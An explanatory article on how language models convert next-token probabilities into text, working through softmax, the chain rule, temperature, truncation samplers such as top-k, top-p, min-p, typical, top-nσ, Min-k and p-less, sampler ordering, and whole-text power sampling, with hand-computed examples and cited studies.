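# How temperature and truncation sampling reshape a language model's output distribution

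## How a language model's probabilities become text

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and a separate procedure picks one. Users can often adjust this procedure. Its best-known setting, temperature, controls how random the pick is. Truncation methods, such as top-k and top-p, rule out the less likely pieces before the pick. These settings change which texts come out and how often, but they leave the model unchanged. Researchers disagree about which setting, if any, gives the model's own probabilities.

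### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from *Context Collapse* (2026), "un", "der" and "stand" are separate tokens. Splitting words this way lets a model form rare or compound words from common parts. The model's vocabulary is the full list of its tokens, typically 50,000 or more, according to *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). The context is the text so far, including whatever the user typed (the prompt).

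For a given context the model computes one number per token in the vocabulary. This number is the logit, a raw score that can take any value, positive or negative. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes where it comes from. The network compresses the context into a single list of some thousands of numbers, every token has a list of the same length, and the logit is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Nothing restricts the result, which makes it convenient for a network to produce. Probabilities are less convenient, since they must be positive and add up to one. A formula named the softmax takes care of that:

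$$p(v \mid c) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u)}$$

Here $c$ is the context, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always 2.72 times as probable. An exponential is never zero, so every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability, even if it makes no sense in that position.

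The probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token form the next-token distribution. In most contexts, a few tokens hold nearly all of the probability. The tens of thousands of others form the tail, which typically holds a few percent in total, according to Aboulalaâ.

### From one token to a whole text

The probability of a whole text follows from the next-token distributions by the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

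$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid c) = p(y_1 \mid c) \times p(y_2 \mid c, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_n \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in their law article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a model may continue "Harry" with "Potter" or with "Truman". In a three-token example based on this choice, the prompt is "The essay is about", each name is one token, and the third token is a special one that marks the end of the text. The probabilities in the table are invented.

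| Text | First token | Second token | End of text | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione Granger | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Harry Potter | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Harry Truman | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

"Harry" is the most likely first token, but the most likely of the three texts begins with "Hermione", because "Granger" is almost certain to follow "Hermione", while "Harry" has several plausible continuations.

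The chain rule is exact. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) note in *Locally Typical Sampling* that any probability distribution over texts can be written this way, provided the vocabulary has an end-of-text token. Without one, the probabilities of all finite texts could not add up to one. Even with one, valid next-token distributions do not guarantee a valid distribution over finished texts. The paper gives an example in which the chance of ending shrinks so fast from step to step that about 58 percent of the probability goes to texts that never end.

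The distribution over texts is far too large to write down. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens, by Aboulalaâ's count, but the probability of any one of them depends on only a hundred next-token distributions, which together contain five million numbers. In practice, therefore, researchers either draw texts from the distribution, which takes one run of the network per token, or compute the probability of a text they already have. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that computing this probability takes a single run, which yields the logits at every position in the text.

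### What training does to the probabilities

A developer starts with a network that makes useless predictions and a very large collection of text, the corpus. The network predicts each next token in the corpus, and a loss function measures its error. For language models this function is the cross-entropy, which *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.61, and as the probability approaches zero the loss grows without limit. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters (its weights) in small steps, one batch of text at a time, to reduce the average loss. Minimising this average is the same as maximising the probability that the model gives to the whole corpus.

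Because the loss is logarithmic, a model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities equal the real frequencies. If "Potter" follows a certain context 60 percent of the time, the best probability to give it is 0.6. A model that gave it 0.99 would have a higher average loss, even though it would still rank the most likely token first. A probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how often a token follows such a context. The loss doesn't measure truth, and Aboulalaâ warns against reading that probability as a degree of belief in what the sentence asserts.

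The phrase "true distribution" is ambiguous. Aboulalaâ complains that much of the literature uses the same letter P for three different things: the unknown distribution of all text in a language, the distribution of the corpus, and the distribution that the trained model defines. Disputes about decoding settings concern the model's distribution, which only approximates the language's, and much of the disagreement is about how far to correct for the model's errors when generating text.

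A model that has gone through only this kind of training is a base model, and it only continues text. Chatbots run on post-trained models, which developers make by training a base model further to follow instructions, hold a character or earn rewards, for instance from a scoring system that imitates human ratings. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, gives the usual objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each text $y$ by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. With $\beta = 1$, if two answers are equally probable under the starting model and one has a reward 2 points higher, that answer becomes 7.4 times as probable as the other. The result is still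 a probability distribution over texts, computed with the same softmax and chain rule, but its probabilities no longer estimate how often a text occurs in the corpus. Aboulalaâ adds that rewards concentrate probability on the preferred answers and so make the model overconfident. Two models post-trained from the same base can also behave quite differently. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points of accuracy on a difficult multiple-choice test, while Hermes-3-8B, which shares its base, lost 19.

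### The model and the decoder

After training, a model's weights are fixed, and so is its distribution for any given context. The model outputs only probabilities, and a decoder, the procedure that picks tokens, turns them into text. Lemley and Cooper stress this division because it explains why one prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The variation comes from the decoder, while the model stays the same. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) builds the division into its mathematics, in which the model supplies a score for each token and a separate specification, made up of constraints and a penalty on certain kinds of distribution, determines how the decoder uses the scores.

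Aboulalaâ divides decoding into two steps. The decoder first transforms the next-token distribution, then draws one token from the result. Temperature, truncation, format constraints and repetition penalties are all part of the transformation. The draw is the same for every method that uses chance. It works like throwing a dart at a random point on a line of length 1, which is cut into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The piece the dart hits is the next token. The model and the transformation set these lengths before the throw, and the throw itself uses no information about language. The chosen token then joins the context and the model computes a new distribution for the next step, so early picks affect the distributions that later picks are drawn from.

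The simplest decoder, unmodified sampling, skips the transformation and draws each token from the model's own probabilities, at temperature 1 and without truncation, bias or penalty. Many papers call this ancestral or pure sampling. Because it draws tokens from left to right, following the chain rule, it produces each text with exactly the probability given by the chain rule. Over many runs, the example above would produce "Hermione Granger" 18% of the time, "Harry Potter" 15%, "Harry Truman" 2% to 3%, and other texts the rest of the time.

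Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling, so in the example it writes "Harry Potter" on every run. It misses the most probable of the three texts because it chooses "Harry" without considering the high probability of "Granger" at a later step. Other decoders search for the most probable whole text. Beam search, for example, extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones.

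Even a search that found the most probable text would not return a representative one. Meister and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most likely sequence of a hundred flips is all heads, but its probability is below one in $10^{22}$, and a typical sequence has about sixty heads. Language behaves similarly when many continuations are plausible. If the most probable token had a probability of 0.9 at each of a hundred steps, unmodified sampling would reproduce the greedy text about once in 38,000 runs.

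The choice of decoder matters little when the distribution has a single sharp peak. Lemley and Cooper gave Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and had it continue greedily, always taking the most probable token. It produced the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, because at each step one token had nearly all the probability. They note that such memorised passages may in effect have only one continuation, or a handful, under any reasonable decoder.

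In principle, greedy decoding gives the same output every time, and Lemley and Cooper got the same output from their extraction on the different hardware they tried. Commercial services are less consistent. Anthropic warned in its API documentation that results would not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0, which corresponds to greedy decoding. Lemley and Cooper list possible causes, including the numerical precision of the weights and, in models that send each input through only some of their components, how inputs are routed.

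Most people use a language model with decoding settings that someone else chose. In July 2026 La Rosa found default temperatures of 1.0 in the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.8 in the popular open-source engine llama.cpp, and 0.6 in the configuration file that accompanies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mistral's model cards recommended 0.15. DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 for its web interface, according to Aboulalaâ, whereas the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose the settings those products use. Chat products also process prompts and filter outputs, so users may never see some text that the model could readily produce. Some providers have begun to remove the settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, which launched on 7 October, can fail with an error if they set temperature, top-p or top-k.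 Aboulalaâ interprets this trend as the decoder becoming a component of the model, which the developer tunes together with the post-training.

### The question

Researchers agree on all of this arithmetic but disagree about whether any decoding setting shows a model's "true" distribution over texts, and about what the other settings do to that distribution. The literature contains four answers.

There are several views on which distribution is the model's own. One is that it is the distribution given by unmodified sampling, since only that procedure produces each text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Another is that the model's real knowledge is what remains after the decoder cuts off the tail, where La Rosa, following earlier work, locates the least reliable estimates. Some practitioners treat the single most likely output as the model's answer and the rest of the distribution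 as variation around it. A fourth view is that a distribution of outputs exists only for a model together with a decoder. Welleck and colleagues call the distribution defined by this pair the "generation distribution".

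## What each sampling method does to the next token

These views differ over particular decoding settings, and the effects of most of them can be worked out by hand in a small example. Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of", and a model with a five-token vocabulary gives "tea" a probability of 0.50, "coffee" 0.20, "water" 0.15, "milk" 0.10 and "soup" 0.05. The table shows the distribution the decoder draws from under each setting, with a dash for a token it can no longer pick. Two rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding.

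| Setting | tea | coffee | water | milk | soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified sampling | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.18 | – | – |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 | – |
| Locally typical, mass 0.3 | – | 0.57 | 0.43 | – | – |

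### Temperature

Temperature is a positive number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u / T)}$$

At $T = 1$, temperature sampling draws from the model's own distribution. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) credits the method to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues.

Dividing the logits by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2. The squares of the five probabilities are 0.25, 0.04, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.325. Dividing each square by that sum gives the second row of the table. At a temperature of 2 the power is one half, so the decoder divides the square roots (0.71, 0.45, 0.39, 0.32 and 0.22) by their sum, 2.08.

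Temperature changes tokens' relative probabilities. If the model makes "tea" 10 times as likely as "soup" at a temperature of 1, "tea" is 100 times as likely at 0.5 and only about 3 times as likely at 2.

In a real vocabulary the effect on the tail can be much larger, because tens of thousands of tokens gain at once. In an idealised case, one token has a probability of 0.95 and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.05 equally, at one in a million each. At a temperature of 1.3, those 50,000 tokens together hold about 56 percent of the probability. They hold 98 percent at 2 and about one part in 7,000 at 0.7. Real tails are not flat, but the example shows how a modest increase in temperature can make a nearly certain step unpredictable.

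Temperature alone never removes a token. It also never changes the ranking, because dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order. As the temperature goes to infinity, all five probabilities approach 0.20, but soup remains the least likely token.

As the temperature falls to zero, the distribution approaches greedy decoding. At 0.1, tea is about 9,500 times as likely as coffee and has 99.99 percent of the probability. How close a low temperature comes to greedy decoding depends on the gap between the leading tokens. If the top two had probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a decoder at a temperature of 0.1 would still pick the second about 44 percent of the time. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software has to handle that setting separately by taking the token with the highest logit.

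Another way of drawing tokens shows directly why greedy decoding is the limit. Ruiz, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSampling*, speed up sampling on graphics processors with a classical result from statistics, the Gumbel-max trick. The decoder adds a separate random number, drawn from a bell-like curve named the Gumbel distribution, to each scaled logit and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, although the decoder never computes a softmax. Multiplying all the totals by $T$ does not change which is the highest, so the rule is equivalent to

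$$v^{*} = \arg\max_v \; (z_v + T\, g_v)$$

where $g_v$ is the random number for token $v$. Temperature is then simply the size of the noise. The logits of tea and coffee differ by 0.92, so in a comparison of the two at a temperature of 1, coffee wins if its noise exceeds tea's by more than 0.92. At 0.1 its noise has to exceed tea's by more than 9.2, which happens about once in 10,000 draws. At zero there is no noise, and the highest logit always wins.

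A decoder can also change the temperature from one step to the next. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) switches between greedy decoding and high-temperature sampling within a single answer. A small classifier, trained on the network's internal activations, predicts the positions where a randomly drawn token is likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and the decoder picks greedily there. In one of the paper's arithmetic problems, such a position follows the words "So the cleats cost", where the greedy continuation, 20, led to the right answer and 30 led to a wrong one.

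### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Truncation removes tokens outright. At every step the decoder chooses a set $A$ of tokens to keep, sets the probability of all others to zero, and divides what is left by its sum:

$$p_A(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \;\text{ if } v \in A, \qquad p_A(v) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) calls $A$ the allowed set. Truncation methods differ only in how they choose this set, and most of their designers wanted to exclude tail tokens whose probabilities they considered unreliable. Truncation doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of tokens in the allowed set. Under top-k with $k = 2$, for example, tea is still 2.5 times as likely as coffee.

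Top-k sampling, which Schaeffer and colleagues credit to Fan and colleagues (2018), keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k = 2$, it keeps tea and coffee, whose probabilities add up to 0.70, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.71 and 0.29. Its weakness is that $k$ is the same at every step. After the words "My name", the early OpenAI model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, according to Hewitt and colleagues, but $k = 40$ would keep 39 other tokens as well. After the word "The", thousands of continuations are plausible, and $k = 40$ would remove nearly all of them.

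Top-p, or nucleus sampling (Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), lets the size of the set vary. With the tokens sorted from most to least probable as $v_1, v_2, \dots$, it keeps the first $j$, where $j$ is the smallest number that satisfies

$$p(v_1) + p(v_2) + \dots + p(v_j) \ge p$$

With $p = 0.8$, the running total goes from 0.50 to 0.70 to 0.85, so three tokens remain. Their total exceeds 0.8 because the decoder keeps or removes whole tokens. After "The", top-p keeps over ten thousand words of GPT-2's vocabulary, while after "My name" a setting of 0.95 keeps only "is". Hewitt and colleagues object to the second result because top-p can remove a token with a probability of almost $1 - p$ when more likely tokens already total at least $p$. In the drinks example, $p = 0.65$ would remove water, which has a probability of 0.15.

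Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares each token with the most probable one and keeps it if

$$p(v) \ge f \times p_{\max}$$

where $f$ is the fraction the user sets. With $f = 0.2$ the threshold is $0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.10$. Milk is exactly on it and stays, since the rule, as La Rosa states it, keeps every token that is at least at the threshold. Only soup goes.

In terms of logits, min-p keeps every token within a fixed distance, $\ln(1/f)$, of the highest logit. This distance is 1.61 for $f = 0.2$ and 3.00 for $f = 0.05$. *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to argue that min-p adapts less than its reputation suggests. The paper also proves that if the logits were spread evenly below the highest one, min-p with fraction $f$ would keep the same tokens as top-p with $p = 1 - f$. The drinks' logits are not spread evenly, and min-p at 0.2 keeps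 four drinks while top-p at 0.8 keeps three.

Hewitt and colleagues proposed a further threshold rule, η-sampling, in which the threshold depends on how spread out the distribution is.

### Locally typical sampling

Top-k, top-p and min-p keep tokens from the most probable down, but locally typical sampling, which Meister and colleagues introduced in 2022, can remove the most probable token. It is based on their hypothesis that people tend to choose words about as informative as the context leads one to expect.

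The information content of a token is $-\ln p(v)$, in units called nats. It is 0.69 for tea, a predictable choice, and 3.00 for soup, a surprising one. The average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, is the entropy of the distribution:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

For the five drinks, the terms are 0.35, 0.32, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.15, which sum to an entropy of 1.33 nats. The decoder sorts the tokens by how far their information content is from the entropy, closest first, and keeps them in that order until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold.

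| Token | Probability | Information content | Distance from 1.33 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| water | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| tea | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| milk | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| soup | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.66 | 1.00 |

With a mass of 0.3, the decoder keeps only coffee and water. It excludes tea, which is as likely as all the other drinks combined, because tea is too predictable.

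The paper's formal definition differs slightly from this procedure. It takes the set with the smallest total distance among all sets that reach the required probability mass. At a mass of 0.3, that set would be tea alone, with a distance of 0.64, compared with 0.84 for coffee and water together. Meister and colleagues describe the sorting procedure for practical use, and Hugging Face's implementation of typical sampling also sorts by distance and then adds up probabilities.

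A mass as low as 0.3 makes the difference from top-p easy to see, but higher values are common. Meister and colleagues tested 0.2 and 0.95 for story generation, and the default in the Hugging Face code is 0.9. The kept tokens must reach the chosen mass, so the dropped tokens have a combined probability of at most one minus that mass. At 0.9, the decoder can drop the most probable token only if its probability is 0.1 or less, which means that no token has a high probability. At 0.8, locally typical sampling and top-p both keep exactly coffee, water and tea. Meister and colleagues note that the two methods also coincide when the entropy is low, since the few reasonable choices are then both probable and close to the average.

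### Top-nσ

Top-nσ sampling, from the 2024 paper by Tang and colleagues, sets its threshold from the logits of the whole vocabulary. If $M$ is the highest logit and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all of them, the decoder keeps token $v$ when

$$z_v \ge M - n\sigma$$

Tang and colleagues found $n = 1$ satisfactory. In the logits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they saw a large bell-shaped mass of tokens, which they regard as noise, and a few tokens far above it that hold most of the probability. The highest logit was usually more than ten standard deviations above the mean. The five-drink example cannot reproduce this gap because $\sigma$ measures the spread of logits across a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

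The rule works like min-p with a fraction that changes from step to step. The fraction is $e^{-n\sigma}$, because a token whose logit is $n\sigma$ below the highest has that fraction of the top token's probability. For $n = 1$ and $\sigma = 1.9$, which Tang and colleagues call typical values, it is 0.15. When the logits are more spread out, $\sigma$ is larger, and the decoder keeps tokens with a smaller fraction of the top token's probability.

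### Why the order of operations matters

Users often combine temperature with truncation, and the result can depend on which the decoder applies first. If it applies min-p at 0.2 to the original probabilities, it removes soup, and a temperature of 2 then gives the remaining four drinks probabilities of 0.38, 0.24, 0.21 and 0.17. If it applies the temperature first, tea falls to 0.34 and soup rises to 0.11. The min-p threshold is then $0.2 \times 0.34 = 0.07$, so all five tokens stay.

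| Settings | Tokens kept if truncation comes first | Tokens kept if temperature comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2, min-p 0.2 | 4 | 5 |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Temperature 0.5, min-p 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.8 | 3 | 2 |

A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect. Applying a temperature of 0.5 before min-p at 0.2 leaves "tea" as the only candidate, so this step becomes greedy.

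Applying temperature $T$ and then min-p with fraction $f$ gives the same distribution as applying min-p with fraction $f^T$ and then temperature. This is because temperature turns a ratio $r$ between a token's probability and the top probability into $r^{1/T}$, and $r^{1/T} \ge f$ is the same condition as $r \ge f^T$. At a temperature of 2, a fraction of 0.2 applied after temperature is equivalent to 0.04 applied before it. At 0.7, a fraction of 0.05 applied after temperature is equivalent to about 0.12 applied before it.

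Raising the temperature before locally typical sampling can remove the most probable token. With a mass of 0.5 and no temperature scaling, the method keeps tea, the most probable token, along with coffee and water. At a temperature of 2, the entropy is 1.54 nats and milk's surprisal is closer to it than tea's, so the method keeps coffee, water and milk.

Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* documentation says that samplers can be combined and that their order affects the final distribution. Suppose a decoder uses top-k at 3 and top-p at 0.55, rescaling after each. If top-k comes first, tea's share rises from 0.50 to 0.59, which exceeds 0.55, so top-p keeps only tea. If top-p comes first, it needs both tea and coffee to reach 0.55, and top-k then removes nothing.

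Of the common engines, llama.cpp has the best-documented order, with truncation before temperature. The web guide *Sampling args in llama-server* gives the full default sequence: two kinds of repetition penalty, top-nσ, top-k, typical, top-p, min-p, XTC (which sometimes discards the likeliest tokens) and temperature. An earlier code change, *server : add "samplers" param to control the samplers order*, already had temperature last and added an option for users to set their own order. In the default order, raising the temperature cannot bring back a token that truncation has removed.

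Other software and published experiments do not all follow this order. La Rosa mainly applied temperature first but also tested the llama.cpp order for top-p and min-p, and found that the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues, who invented min-p, applied temperature after truncation in their first study with human raters and before it in their second. Results from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even where the nominal settings are the same.

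### Samplers that keep the same tokens at every temperature

For top-k and top-nσ the order makes no difference. Temperature does not change the ranking, so the $k$ most probable tokens are the same before and after scaling. For top-nσ, Tang and colleagues give a short proof. Dividing all logits by $T$ also divides the highest logit and the standard deviation by $T$, so the test for keeping a token becomes

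$$\frac{z_v}{T} \ge \frac{M}{T} - \frac{n\sigma}{T}$$

and $T$ cancels. Min-p lacks this property because its distance below the top logit, $\ln(1/f)$, is fixed and does not shrink when temperature pulls the logits together.

With top-k at 2, tea and coffee are the only candidates at every temperature, but their probabilities change from 0.71 and 0.29 at a temperature of 1 to 0.52 and 0.48 at 10. Truncation determines which tokens are candidates, and temperature determines how evenly the decoder draws among them. The same is true of any truncation rule if the decoder applies it before temperature scaling, as llama.cpp does.

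Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, designed a sampler with this property in mind. They object to top-nσ because its standard deviation depends mostly on the many thousands of irrelevant tokens. Min-k instead searches for a cliff near the top of the ranking. It sorts the logits from highest to lowest, $l_1 \ge l_2 \ge \dots \ge l_V$, and gives each position a score:

$$w_i = \frac{l_i - l_{i+1}}{R} \cdot \frac{1}{i}, \qquad R = l_1 - l_V$$

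Each position's score is the drop from its logit to the next one, divided by the whole range $R$ and by the position. The decoder cuts the list after the position with the highest score. If the first logits were 10, 9.8, 9.7 and 5.0, with only small drops after that, the first three drops would be 0.2, 0.1 and 4.7. Leaving out $R$, which is the same at every position, and dividing by 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.2, 0.05 and 1.57, so the decoder would keep three tokens. For the five drinks, the drop from tea to coffee is the largest, so the first position has the highest score and Min-k keeps only tea.

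Ding and colleagues prove that temperature does not move the cliff, since it divides the drops and the range by the same number. The cliff would stay in the same place without the range, because the range scales every score by the same factor and so does not change which score is highest. Yet they report that outputs collapsed at high temperatures when they left the range out, which the formula for the cliff cannot explain.

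The proof also leaves out Min-k's minimum number of tokens, which prevents it from keeping a single token when the distribution is almost flat. The minimum is $\tau / R$ rounded down, with $\tau = 3$ by default, and it changes with temperature if the decoder applies temperature before truncating. For the drinks, the range $R$ is 2.30, which gives a minimum of one token. A temperature of 2 reduces the range to 1.15 and raises the minimum to two, and a temperature of 4 raises it to five, the whole vocabulary. Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by truncating first, which makes the set of kept tokens independent of temperature under any truncation rule. In a full vocabulary the range is normally much wider than 3, so the minimum has no effect.

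La Rosa groups Min-k with p-less sampling, as two samplers published in 2026 for which temperature does not change which tokens survive. For p-less this is not strictly true. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, which first appeared in September 2025, compute the threshold after applying temperature and say that it moves with temperature. The rule keeps every token whose probability is at least the sum of all the squared probabilities:

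$$p(v) \ge \sum_u p(u)^2$$

The sum on the right is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. Tan and colleagues treat the model's distribution as the best available estimate of which token is correct, and on that assumption the sum is also the chance that a random draw is correct. The rule keeps a token only if its probability is at least this sum. The user sets no parameters, and the rule always keeps at least one token because the sum cannot exceed the highest probability. When the distribution is flatter, the sum is smaller and the rule tends to keep more tokens.

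For the drinks, the sum gives a threshold of 0.325, and only tea passes. At a temperature of 2, the threshold falls to 0.23 and coffee rises to 0.21, so still only tea passes. At 4, the threshold is 0.207 and coffee, at 0.211, also passes. The set of kept tokens therefore changes slowly with temperature. Min-p at 0.2 keeps all five tokens at a temperature of 4.

Tan and colleagues also offer a looser variant for tasks where diversity matters more. It lowers the threshold $L$ by $(1 - L)/(V - 1)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. With five tokens, the threshold falls from 0.325 to 0.156, so coffee is kept along with tea. With 50,000 tokens, the reduction is at most 0.00002, so the variant differs noticeably from the original only when the distribution is so flat that the threshold itself is tiny.

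## From single tokens to whole texts: what stays reachable

These settings act on one next-token distribution at a time, but a user receives a whole text. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, while only one can follow B. Each text that begins with A then has a probability of 0.06, and the one that begins with B has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it produces a text less than a sixth as probable as the most probable one.

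| Texts | Unmodified sampling | Temperature 0.5, token by token | Temperature 0.5, whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text that begins with B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Each text that begins with A | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| All ten A texts together | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

### One temperature, two distributions

The third column shows what a decoder does at a temperature of 0.5. It squares 0.6 and 0.4 and rescales them, which lowers B to 0.31. The ten endings of A are equally likely, so temperature does not change their shares. The last column applies the same temperature to the probabilities of whole texts:

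$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

The sum runs over all possible texts $y'$. Each A text now has a weight of 0.0036 and the B text has 0.16. The weights add up to 0.196, so B's probability rises to 0.82. At a temperature of 2, the order of the two methods reverses. B has a probability of 0.45 when the decoder works token by token, but 0.21 when the temperature applies to whole texts.

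Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the token-by-token method "myopic". Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the whole-text version the power distribution, with $\alpha = 1/T$ as the power, and prove that lowering the temperature token by token does not sample from it. The difference lies in how each method treats the continuations of a token. The whole-text distribution gives the first token $v$ a weight of

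$$p(v)^{1/T} \times \sum_{c} p(c \mid v)^{1/T}$$

where $c$ runs over all continuations of $v$. An ordinary decoder uses only the first factor. The second factor is 1 for B, which has a single certain continuation, and 0.1 for A, whose ten continuations each contribute 0.01. A's weight is therefore 0.036 and B's is 0.16, as before. At temperatures below 1 this factor penalises tokens that lead to many uncertain continuations.

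In an example from Shih and colleagues, a model choosing an action gives "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" a probability of 0.3 each, and irrelevant answers get the remaining 0.1. A developer might lower the temperature to remove the irrelevant answers. But two of the actions start with "tap", so that word has a probability of 0.6, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing "close door" does too. If the temperature were applied to whole answers instead of to each token, the probability of each of the three actions would approach a third.

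Lowering the temperature can also make whole texts more varied. In the A and B example, the entropy over whole texts is 2.05 nats under unmodified sampling. A temperature of 0.5 applied token by token raises it to 2.21, because the decoder starts more often with A, which has the ten endings. The same temperature applied to whole texts lowers the entropy to 0.90. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that raising the temperature always increases the entropy of a single next-token distribution, unless all its tokens are equally likely, and gives a two-token example in which raising it lowers the entropy of the whole text. The paper leaves open how often this happens in real language models.

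### Why decoders do not apply temperature to whole texts

The obstacle is the sum in the denominator. Token-by-token decoding sums about 50,000 numbers at each step, but the whole-text version sums over every possible text, and there are far too many texts of even a hundred tokens to add up. Computing the distribution one token at a time does not avoid this problem, because the second factor in the weight above is itself a sum over all continuations.

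But the ratio of two texts' probabilities does not depend on the sum. Karan and Du use this in the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose sum is unknown. The sampler generates a draft, picks a random position in it and regenerates everything after that point. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is and how likely the regeneration step was to produce it. With enough repetitions, the drafts follow the whole-text distribution.

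Karan and Du built each answer in blocks of 192 tokens with ten rewrites per block, at a temperature of 0.25. They estimate that this method generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.8 percent with ordinary sampling, 62.8 percent at a token-level temperature of 0.25 and 70.6 percent with their sampler. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, the same model solved 74.0 percent.

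Two methods from 2026 aim for the same distribution more efficiently. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) estimates the second factor from a sample of continuations. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) generates many drafts in parallel and weights each one to correct for the difference between the sampler and the whole-text distribution. At intervals, it drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high weights.

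Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of these samplers reaches its target with a realistic amount of compute. In their test of Power-SMC with 64 drafts, a few drafts soon carried nearly all the weight, and within 64 tokens the set was equivalent to only about 8 equally weighted drafts. The final drafts had just 6 distinct openings among them. The sampled texts were also about equally probable at target temperatures of 0.67 and 0.25, although the two target distributions differ.

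Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler rule, which runs 16 drafts at a temperature of 0.25 and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and duplicates them. With the Qwen base model, it solved 70.0 percent of MATH500, three problems fewer than Power-SMC (70.6 percent), while token-level temperature alone solved 63.1 percent. On this evidence, most of the gain over token-level temperature comes from selecting probable texts, and little from matching the whole-text distribution.

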